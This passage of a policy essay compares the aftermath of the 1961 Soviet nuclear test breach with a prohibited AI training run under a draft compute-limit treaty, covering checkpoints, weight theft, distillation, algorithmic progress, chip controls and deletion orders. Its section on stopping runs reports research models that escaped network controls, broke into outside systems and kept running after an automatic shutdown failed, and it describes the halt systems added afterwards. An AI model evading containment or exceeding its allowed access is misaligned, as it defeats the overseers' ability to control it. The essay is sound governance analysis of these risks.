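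Kennedy gave the public a similar account in a broadcast address on 2 March 1962, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). He said the tests had not made the Soviet Union superior, but had given its laboratories "a mass of data and experience" to analyse over the next two or three years in preparation for another series. But the next series began that August. The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group reported in October that the Soviet Union had exploded about 30 more devices by early that month, with a combined yield of 130 megatons.

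The American reply came in stages:

| Date | American action | Days after the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 1961 | Kennedy orders underground tests | 4 |
| 15 September 1961 | First underground test | 14 |
| 2 November 1961 | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 62 |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy authorises an atmospheric series | 182 |
| 25 April 1962 | First atmospheric test | 236 |

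The underground tests were a minor series because the country was not ready for major experiments. Kennedy said that important questions, especially about missile defence and larger weapons, needed explosions in the atmosphere, and that the data from the last American atmospheric tests, in 1958, could "tell us no more". This is consistent with the later experience of stockpile stewardship, because old results can support designs similar to those tested for a very long time and still leave other questions unanswered.

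### McNaughton's "substantial jump"

In January 1962, John McNaughton, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, drew a general lesson from these events in a letter to Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning (*Letter from McNaughton to Rostow, January 3*). He saw two defects in the comprehensive treaty that the United States and Britain were offering. The first was that inspectors might miss small underground tests, an objection that officials had "boiled, fried, poached and scrambled" for years. The second, which had attracted almost no attention before September 1961, was that even if the treaty worked as well as its most optimistic supporters hoped, the United States would learn of Soviet tests "only after they had occurred". The Soviet Union could therefore get "a substantial jump on a trusting United States".

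The events of 1961 are a good test of this claim because detection was hardly an issue. Moscow had announced its intentions, and even without the announcement, American monitors would have had little trouble detecting explosions of several megatons. Six months earlier, Fisk had reported for an expert panel, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*, that the existing American network had a 60 to 90% chance of detecting and identifying a 5 kt explosion in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union. The United States knew about the breach at once but was still almost eight months behind in atmospheric testing.

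The violator's head start lasts for as long as the injured state needs to detect, decide and respond, the same three periods that count under Nitze's standard. In 1961 deciding and preparing took almost all of the 236 days. Detection took almost no time, so better sensors would have made very little difference. The violator can decide and prepare in secret beforehand, but the injured state might not start until it has seen the explosion.

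McNaughton thought that a comprehensive treaty might make the problem worse, because Americans would be more likely to keep their test sites ready under an obviously fragile moratorium than under the "tranquilizing conditions" of a formal treaty. He conceded that the Soviet Union was less likely to break an elaborate treaty than a hasty promise, and he did not recommend that the United States drop its support for the treaty.

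Kennedy was even more pessimistic about readiness. He said in March 1962 that his administration had explored permanent standby and found it "impossible of execution", because good scientists will not spend years preparing an experiment that may never take place. Yet when he paused underground tests for negotiations in January 1963, he said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) that the country was maintaining its readiness to resume "at any time". This was probably because the laboratories had by then been testing for more than a year. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 let them continue underground, so they stayed in practice. A complete ban removes that practice, so McNaughton's worry is stronger under the CTBT than it was under the 1963 treaty.

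But a jump in data does not immediately become a jump in weapons. According to the intelligence estimate of September 1961, new designs from the Soviet tests were very unlikely to reach the armed forces within the next few months. By Nitze's standard, a response that takes eight months is fast enough if the violator needs years to deploy what it has learned. McNaughton showed that detection cannot prevent the violator from learning first, but he did not show that the lead lasts.

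### What testing in reply restores

The obvious reply to McNaughton is that the injured state can test too. This is Iklé's restorative measure, and the United States took it. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, according to Burr and Montford. American analysts then judged that the military balance had held up fairly well. The NSAM 205 Committee (1963), which assessed Soviet gains for the US government, found in February that the previous year's tests of weapons between about 100 kt and a megaton had brought no advances of major military significance. In August it added that two years of fission tests had given the Soviet Union better warheads for tactical and defensive use but had not significantly changed its military capabilities.

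These findings are probably the episode's strongest evidence that the United States could recover from the breach. But they are American estimates, and the August one came ten days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed, when the administration was trying to get it through the Senate. Still, they came after two large Soviet test series, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever tests first gains a lasting military advantage.

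A state that responds to a violation with its own tests gets its own data, not the violator's, and may choose to study different questions. The Soviet Union had concentrated on large thermonuclear weapons, while Kennedy's first priority was to learn how enemy explosions would affect American radar, communications and missiles. The two programmes could balance each other militarily even if the two countries learned different things from them.

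Responding with more tests also does not erase what the violator learned. By the end of 1962, both Soviet and American designers knew more than they had in August 1961. That may have been good enough if the ban was meant to keep the two sides level, but if it was meant to prevent either from developing better thermonuclear weapons, the American tests added to the loss.

The ban itself is even harder to recover by these means. On 3 September 1961, two days after the first explosion in the Soviet test series, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. They were prepared to let the Soviet Union keep whatever it had gained so far without trying to match it, although nobody who drafted the offer seriously expected Khrushchev to accept. He rejected it on 9 September. In late November, after completing its series, the Soviet Union proposed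 a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, together with a moratorium on underground tests. The Western governments refused, partly because they still wanted international inspection but mainly, Jacobson and Stein suggest, because they wanted to remain free to test if the Soviet results had shifted the balance.

An injured state can return to the ban immediately and leave the violator ahead in data, or it can keep the ban suspended while it catches up. The second course gives the violator a reason to test again and can also do harm directly. Sakharov calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere, even by a relatively clean weapon, would cause about 6,600 early deaths worldwide over the following 8,000 years. At that rate, the 50-megaton test alone would cause 330,000. An American test in reply could not prevent any of those deaths and would add more.

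The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere less than two years after the Soviet breach. But Burr and Montford conclude that it also made underground tests routine and helped both superpowers keep developing weapons. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996. The breach was only one reason for the delay, since negotiators were deadlocked over inspections both before and after it. But the breach ended American willingness to rely on promises alone. In January 1963 Kennedy said that the United States had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

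## The case that a prohibited training run leaves more behind than a test

A prohibited training run leaves the violator with a model it can use almost as soon as the run ends, normally after some post-training, whereas a nuclear test leaves it with data about a weapon it still has to build.

This makes Nitze's standard harder to meet. A tester usually needs years to gain a usable advantage, so other states can make most of their response after the explosion. But a developer needs only days or weeks after its run ends, so other governments would have to act during the run, which lasts weeks or months if it is large. A government that took 236 days to respond, as the United States did in 1961 before its first atmospheric test, would be too late to stop a 100-day run, though shutting down a data centre should take less preparation than a test series.

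A model is also much cheaper to copy than a weapon. A factory has to build each new warhead, whereas a new copy of a model takes only a file transfer and some chips to run it on.

The contrast isn't always this sharp. A state may already have built several devices of the design it tests, in which case a successful test shows that it has usable weapons. A training run can also fail, or produce a model no better than those already in use. The argument applies to runs that produce something the ban was meant to prevent.

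### What the same chips could do next

Suppose a developer trains a model with N = 10^11 weights on D = 10^13 tokens, the word-pieces into which developers cut text. By the usual approximation, training takes

6ND = 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is six times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. It is also a little more than the 5 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the file is about 200 GB. It fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in under half an hour.

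If the run took 100 days, the chips together performed about 6.9 × 10^17 operations a second. In practice, chips work well below their rated speed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips with the same rated speed as Nvidia's H100 reach 15 to 35% of it during pre-training. On that assumption, the developer needed between 2,000 and 4,700 such chips.

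To produce one token, a finished model needs only the prediction step, about 2N operations or 2 × 10^11 here. If the chips ran the model as efficiently as they trained it, they could produce

6.9 × 10^17 ÷ (2 × 10^11) ≈ 3.5 million tokens a second.

At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough to run about 70,000 copies at once. The model's size cancels out of this calculation. If training on D tokens took T seconds, the same chips can produce 3D/T tokens a second, so in another 100 days they could write three times as much text as the developer used for training.

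The estimate of 70,000 copies is generous. Chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training one, partly because they spend more time fetching numbers from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, there would be 7,000 copies. The 2N rule also leaves out the extra computation needed for long documents. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed for both training and running them. Each "copy" is just one stream of text. All 70,000 streams would share the model's mistakes, so they are worth less than 70,000 different experts, and the arithmetic does not measure how good the model is.

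Even so, running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The weights in the example would fit in the memory of three H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could run about 160 copies of the model while operating at a tenth of its rated speed. Training the model on that cluster, at 35% of its rated speed, would take 34 years. A limit that makes secret training impractical may still allow secret use, so controlling chips matters after a breach as well as before one.

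### Checkpoints from an unfinished run

During a long run, developers regularly save the model because they could otherwise lose weeks of work to a hardware fault. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, contains the current weights and usually the additional numbers needed to resume training, so it can be several times the size of the finished file. A checkpoint is also a working model, although less capable than the finished one should be.

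In the example, the run passes the 10^24 FLOP limit on its 17th day. If inspectors stop it on day 50, the latest checkpoint has had about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, three times the limit. The violator has lost half of the planned computation but probably much less than half of the model's abilities, since each doubling of training tends to bring a modest improvement. Developers usually adjust the weights in smaller and smaller steps towards the end of a run. A checkpoint from before that stage tends to be worse than a model that completed a shorter run, but a little more training can make up much of the difference.

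If inspectors arrive the day before a nuclear test, the state keeps its device but gets no measurements. Stopping a training run early, by contrast, is only a partial remedy unless the inspectors also get hold of every checkpoint. The proposal to make a prohibited run take a hundred times as long would help, because inspectors would be more likely to find the run before it passed the limit.

Public evidence on stolen checkpoints is thin. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs models for other companies, disclosed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The intruders seem to have been criminals seeking login credentials so they could resell access to AI models, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*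 (Yang, 2026) on the Chinese site DoNews. They may therefore have had little interest in the unfinished models, and Fireworks was not training a leading model of its own. Still, the case shows that thieves can come across part-trained weights while looking for something else.

### Theft and release of finished weights

The violator keeps the model's weights unless someone takes them away. Other people may also obtain the weights, and punishing the violator would not stop them from using the model. A thief would get the result of the whole training run without having to repeat it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) warned that anyone who compromised a developer's weights would have "direct access to the crown jewels" and could misuse them almost without restraint.

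Developers' security was uneven in 2026. In April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, a powerful model, an unauthorised group reportedly reached it through access that the company had given to a contractor. The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that discusses both incidents, puts the leading developers at about the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees but not the best-resourced states.

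Neither incident was a theft of weights. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model, but there is no indication that it copied the weights. No theft of a leading developer's finished weights seems to have become public. This is only slightly reassuring, because a careful thief would keep quiet and the developer might never notice.

A developer can also publish its weights deliberately. Chinese companies in particular have embraced such "open-weight" releases, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026). *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that any ability of the leading models was likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That estimate would not carry over directly to a ban, because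 it was made when many developers could legally train large models. Under a ban, other developers could not lawfully carry out the training runs needed to catch up, but they would not need to if the violator published its weights. A government that expected to lose its model to inspectors might even see publication as a way to save it.

### Outputs and distillation

People who can use a model but cannot copy its weights may still acquire some of its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Once they have saved enough answers, they no longer need the original, so deleting its weights does not stop them.

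The amounts of text involved can be small. At its theoretical speed, the cluster in the example could write 10 billion tokens in about 48 minutes. Training an existing model with 10^11 weights on them would take

6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is below the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. A dataset of 10 billion tokens would probably pass on only part of what the original model can do, and the other model must be fairly capable already.

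American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers are distilling American models on a large scale. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies concluded from this scale that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, according to CyberScoop. In February, Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google had described an attack with 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. More than 13 million of the exchanges with Claude came from MiniMax.

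It is much less clear how much these campaigns achieved. Just Security pointed out that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a distillation campaign, and that it probably varies with the ability being copied and the developer's skill. Even President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in an April memorandum that foreign developers could not replicate the full capabilities of the American models (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). Kratsios also argued that the distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at blocking distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

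That last argument is probably right about a company that wants to keep up with each new American model, but it's less reassuring about a ban. If the ban exists because a certain ability is dangerous, a distilled model with that ability is dangerous even if it never improves, and blocking later queries does not affect the model.

### Methods and the compute limit

The people who carried out a prohibited run still know how they did it, whatever happens to the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), argues that methods are much harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and are often simple enough to pass on in a conversation. The report lists 44 ways an adversary might obtain them, and the experts consulted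 for it thought that recruiting or exploiting people was highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Employees also give methods away by accident, in conference talks or over dinner. Some methods can also be worked out from stolen weights.

For a ban based on FLOP, better methods create a problem that the nuclear test ban does not have, because less computation then produces the same ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the relation is

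effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

Suppose training a model with a certain dangerous ability used to take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit in the MIRI draft. A new method that cuts the requirement tenfold would reduce it to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft allows with approval. A developer that discovered the method during a prohibited run could surrender the weights, pay its fine, and train an equivalent model within the limit. Inspectors would see the code and data before approving the run, but they would have to recognise how good the method was before anyone had trained the model.

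Better designs may reduce the yield a state needs for its next nuclear test, but they can't make that test legal under a zero-yield rule, which prohibits any yield, however small.

Scher and colleagues saw this problem, so their draft restricts research as well as training. The treaty text on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines the methods it covers very broadly, but excludes techniques such as prompting that do not change the weights. Such restrictions could slow the discovery of new methods. Once a violator's staff know a method, however, the restrictions can do little more than forbid them to use it or pass it on.

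### How quickly methods improve

Researchers disagree about how fast better methods erode a compute limit, and their estimates differ by a factor of 20.

The most widely used figure, cited by the MIRI drafters and also used by the RAND team, is a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, the compute needed for training halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, also gives two other estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

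MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. For each of a series of scores on an index of model ability, it plots the models that reached that score with less training compute than any model before them. The slope of the line for each score gives a rate of improvement. The weighted average of the slopes is about 60-fold a year, and the median is about 16-fold.

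The table shows how long a tenfold reduction would take at each of these rates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year | Time to a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-month halving, used by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Computation to run open models | About 3× | 25 months |
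| Amodei's guess | Overall progress in methods | About 4× | 20 months |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | Least training compute to reach a given score | About 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | Least training compute to reach a given score | About 60× | 7 months |

The agreement among the lower estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them, and Amodei's number was openly a guess. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* based its 60-fold figure on an average with subjectively chosen weights. In the discussion of that work, the author said that the median was more robust to outliers and accepted that the lack of good compute figures for many proprietary models was a weakness, though one more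 likely to make the estimate too low than too high.

The higher estimates also concern a somewhat different question, which is how cheaply a developer can reach a level that somebody else has already reached, possibly with help from published methods and the outputs of stronger models. This is arguably the more relevant question for a ban, because after a violator has trained a powerful model, other governments want to know how soon someone could match it with a permitted run. On the MIRI figures, that may take less than a year.

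But some methods may save a lot of computation only in very large runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, asks how much of the past improvement in methods was of this kind. A method that saves a factor of ten at 10^26 FLOP might save much less at 2 × 10^23, in which case the example above is too pessimistic and a low limit will last longer than the table suggests. A ban would probably also slow the search for new methods, and all these rates come from years when developers could experiment freely. In a post about countries that stay outside its proposed treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team judged that better methods might eventually cancel out the treaty members' advantage in chips, but that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to get that far.

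The size of a training run is an unreliable guide to a model's ability. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI regards this as an exception and expects training runs to start growing again.

### How much one run adds to the experiments before it

Someone might object that a single training run teaches its developer very little. Developers test their ideas in many smaller experiments and start the big run only when they are fairly confident of the result. If so, most of the methods would exist even without the prohibited run, and they should not be counted as something the breach left behind.

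Spending figures support this. Denain and Wu estimated the share of three companies' research and development computing spending that went to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public. The share was 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released.

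These are rough estimates. Denain and Wu had to assume rental prices and efficiency for the chips, and much of MiniMax's total depends on a guess about one family of video models. Without that family, its share drops to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, the final run's share of the operations is probably higher. But the final run would have to be several times larger than estimated to account for most of them.

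The objection is therefore a good one about methods. A nuclear test may even leave behind more knowledge of methods than a training run, because a laboratory cannot get the same measurements from smaller experiments. The final training run does show whether methods that worked on a small scale also work on a large one, and what goes wrong when they don't. That is useful, but it may add only modestly to what the developer had already learned.

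The objection does not apply to the weights, however, because only the large run produces the finished model. The final run's low share of spending also makes a breach harder to undo. If that run costs about a tenth of the whole effort, a developer that loses its weights but keeps its methods can replace the model for that fraction of the original cost, provided it can get the chips. A competitor that learned the methods could save money in the same way. Companies that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments, so Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their data. MiniMax's higher share of spending on the final run fitted the idea, but Z.ai's share did not, and they drew no firm conclusion from three companies.

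Not all experiments are small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that testing whether a method still works at scale takes a lot of computation. Under the MIRI draft, an experiment above 10^24 FLOP would itself be a prohibited run, so a developer that had always obeyed the limit would have no experiments of that size to learn from. It would learn more from its first violation than a company like OpenAI learns from one more large run, especially if the violation went far beyond the limit.

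## The case that what a training run leaves can be contained

A file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips. A violator that keeps its model but loses its chips is in much the same position as a state that has tested a bomb design but has no plutonium. A breach is recoverable if the violator can be denied a lasting advantage, and other governments can do that without erasing anything if they can count the chips, monitor them and, if necessary, take them away. The violator is weaker still if inspectors caught the run midway, only a few people hold the weights, or better models soon make this one outdated.

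### Chips as the bottleneck

Very few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Their MIRI draft would use this narrow supply chain to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Each country would also have 120 days to find every existing cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility and give the technical body a register. After that, it would need approval to move any of them again.

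A cluster with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a limit on a cluster's memory, to make it harder to spread one training run over many small sites.

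Controlling chips works best against uses that need many copies of a model. A violator that wanted its model to do the work of thousands of AI researchers would need a large data centre, which other governments could find and shut down. But one copy may be enough to advise a small group on making a biological weapon. Whether governments can recover from the breach therefore depends partly on which of these dangers the ban was meant to prevent.

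The draft's plan for monitoring chips would also work better before a breach than after one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could slow the connections and leave a data centre able to run old models but unable to train new ones. But once a violator has finished training a model, slow connections would still let it run that model, which is what other governments would then want to stop. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is putting an existing one to dangerous use. They add that the second task may become impossible if models keep improving before an agreement starts.

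As a crude fallback, the draft requires the owner to switch off a cluster if the technical body cannot be sure what it is doing, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. This would work on declared chips, but it would also stop every lawful service they provide. Chips that inspectors could disable remotely would be better, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing ones that a competent state could not secretly tamper with would take two to five years. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate.

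### How few chips are enough

Training a large model or serving millions of users takes many chips, but running a single copy does not. To hold a model in memory, a violator needs at least

number of chips = (number of weights × bytes per weight) ÷ memory per chip.

An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so a model with 10^11 weights at two bytes each needs three chips. Developers often compress finished weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, and the same model then fits on one chip. A model with a trillion weights, compressed the same way, would take up 500 GB and fit on seven, though a working system needs some extra memory. Both models fit well within the draft's limit of 16 chips.

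The number of copies also depends on how many weights the model uses for each token. The 16-chip cluster that could run about 160 copies of the example model could run about 1,600 copies of a model a tenth the size. The smaller model would usually be less capable, but distillation can narrow the gap.

*The Price of Progress* estimated that the computation needed to run a model of a given ability was falling threefold each year. If that continued, a task that needs 1,000 chips now would need only 16 in a little under four years. The fall would probably be slower under a ban, because part of it came from developers training new and more efficient models, which a ban would restrict. The violator could still compress its model and write better software to run it, but nobody knows how much of the threefold rate would remain.

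AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, which makes containment easier. If governments controlled all new production, a hidden cluster would gradually wear out or become outdated, and the violator might lose the means to run its model. But it would still have the model file if the controls later lapsed.

### Obsolescence with and without a ban

Where developers compete freely, a stolen or illegal model soon loses its advantage. Epoch AI estimated that the abilities of the leading models become widely available in less than a year. If that is right, a leading model will be fairly ordinary a year after it is stolen. This is a good argument about theft in 2026, but it mostly fails under a ban that works, because legal models stop improving and the violator's model stays ahead.

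Suppose that the best models at the start of a ban took 10^26 FLOP to train, and that a violator then uses the same methods to train one with 3 × 10^26. Under the MIRI draft, other developers may keep using their old models but may not train a new one with more than 10^24. To match the violator from scratch within the limit, they need methods 300 times as efficient. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, that takes

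ln 300 ÷ ln g years.

At the threefold rate that the drafters use, legal developers would catch up in just over five years. At the 60-fold rate, they would catch up in about 17 months. But the draft also restricts research into better methods, so compliance by everyone else would prolong the violator's lead. If those restrictions worked perfectly, g would be 1 and legal developers would never catch up.

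Limited post-training of older models might narrow the gap. Other governments could also agree to train a matching model, though the MIRI researchers think that would add to the danger.

A small breach may give the violator no lead. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the draft would let people keep using them. A run a few times over the limit would probably produce a model weaker than the best of these, unless the violator had better methods. For a large breach, though, obsolescence is the weakest argument for containment. That argument also applies only to relative advantage, because a dangerous ability stays dangerous unless defences improve.

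### Stopping a run midway

If inspectors stop a run before post-training, the violator has an unfinished model that predicts text but may follow instructions badly. But finishing the model can take far less hardware than pre-training it. Sixteen H100s running at their rated speed could perform 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit for post-training, in about ten weeks. Governments that stop the main run but miss one checkpoint and one small cluster may only have delayed the violator.

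How quickly a developer can stop its own models also matters, and the best public evidence on this comes from OpenAI in 2026. In July, one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

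On 20 September another research model found a gap in its network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new run.

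OpenAI described its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The most relevant is a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself goes down (OpenAI's *Control Room*). The halt acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Temporarily stored permission checks cause the 35-second delay, which OpenAI is trying to reduce to zero, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

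The improvement from hours to seconds could substantially reduce how much gets out. At its theoretical speed, the cluster in the earlier example could write about 30 billion tokens in two and a half hours, three times as many as the distillation example used. In 35 seconds it could write only about 120 million.

A halt leaves the weights intact, however, because the latest checkpoint is still on a disk. OpenAI's experience shows that a developer can interrupt its most important work for days or weeks and then resume, so a government that orders a pause is making a technically reasonable demand. But OpenAI wanted to stop, so its experience is little guide to a developer that is hiding a run, which could leave out the halt system. For an unwilling developer, inspectors would need chips that stop unless an outside body keeps renewing their permission, and those depend on the same tamper-resistant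 hardware that nobody has yet finished.

### What deletion can establish

If a developer keeps its weights on a few guarded machines and gives only a handful of staff access, investigators have a short list of places to search and people to question. But one person could defeat them by carrying out a copy on a drive, and a developer may not know every route out of its network. OpenAI believed that its research machines could not reach the internet, and it was wrong twice in three months. The accounts of those incidents describe messages and break-ins, not copied weights. Still, anyone who certifies that no copy has left a building has to know every way one could have left.

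When inspectors find a copy of the model, they can run it to check that it is the right one, record a digital fingerprint of the file, and watch staff wipe or shred every drive that held it. They can also go through the backups and access logs. This leaves no doubt about what has happened to that copy, unlike an attempt to train dangerous abilities out of weights that the violator keeps, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists.

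A search can make another copy less likely. Suppose inspectors begin by thinking there is a 30% chance of a hidden copy, and that their search would find one 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

A second, equally good search would bring it below 2% only if the two searches were independent. They probably would not be, because both could miss a drive in a private safe for the same reason.

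Chips are easier to account for than weights, because each one comes from a factory and most have serial numbers. The MIRI draft treats even a broken chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. A similar certificate for weights would cover only the copies that somebody had declared or found, because nobody can keep a register of them all.

Deletion is still worth demanding because it stops the violator from using the model openly and makes any later use a clear new offence. If the weights turned up on a server, a company that had certified their destruction would find it much harder to blame a mistake than one that had kept them under seal.

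### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has already ordered companies to destroy models, mainly ones built from data the company had no right to use. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because it takes away what the company gained by breaking the law.

Earlier violators usually kept their algorithms even when they had to delete the data. Google and YouTube kept theirs after a case about children's privacy, according to the law firm Weil (2021). This changed in 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy algorithms derived from information it had collected without proper notice and consent. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe that order and the next one, against the photo app Everalbum. One commissioner called the Everalbum order "an important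 course correction".

The Everalbum order covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data, and gave the company 90 days to delete them. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had done so. The law firm Mintz (2024) took this to show that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but it shows only that the company told the FTC it had destroyed them.

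The FTC's 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo concerned children's data collected through a weight-loss app. The companies had to confirm in a sworn statement, under penalty of perjury, that they had deleted the data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). This gave an executive a personal reason to be careful, but the evidence of deletion was still the companies' own statement.

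Later orders covered the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Rite Aid order, which dealt with discriminatory use of facial surveillance, extended deletion to third parties, according to *FTC's Rite Aid Order*. This precedent is useful because weights may spread to suppliers and partners. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, distinguishes orders based on how a company got its data from orders based on how it used its model. A prohibited training run could use lawfully obtained data and produce a model that nobody uses, so a ban would have to make the computation itself a ground for deletion.

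The FTC's orders are better evidence that regulators can order a model deleted than that anyone can verify the deletion. A company in Everalbum's position can often train a replacement on lawful data, so it gains little by hiding the old model and risks substantial legal penalties. A state that has trained the most capable model in the world would gain far more by keeping a copy, and its officials would not fear a perjury charge.

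### What the MIRI draft provides after a breach

Much of the draft's article on training deals with runs a country has declared. During an approved run, the technical body may ask for checkpoints, including the final model. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it may pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. Inspectors would learn from the checkpoints what a given amount of computation can produce. But a violator will not hand over checkpoints from a run it is hiding. Every checkpoint an honest developer supplies is also one more copy to guard.

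An alternative version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is laxer in one respect. Its Article IV allows a declared run to go ahead without written approval if the inspectorate has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days.

A country accused by another of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the United States and China both agree to a challenge inspection, the accused country must let inspectors into the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may search people and vehicles as they leave. They would have a good chance of catching a lorry full of chips, but the 200 GB file in the example could leave over a network in less than half an hour. Because both the United States and China must agree, either could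 also block an inspection of its own sites, although each would still have its own intelligence agencies.

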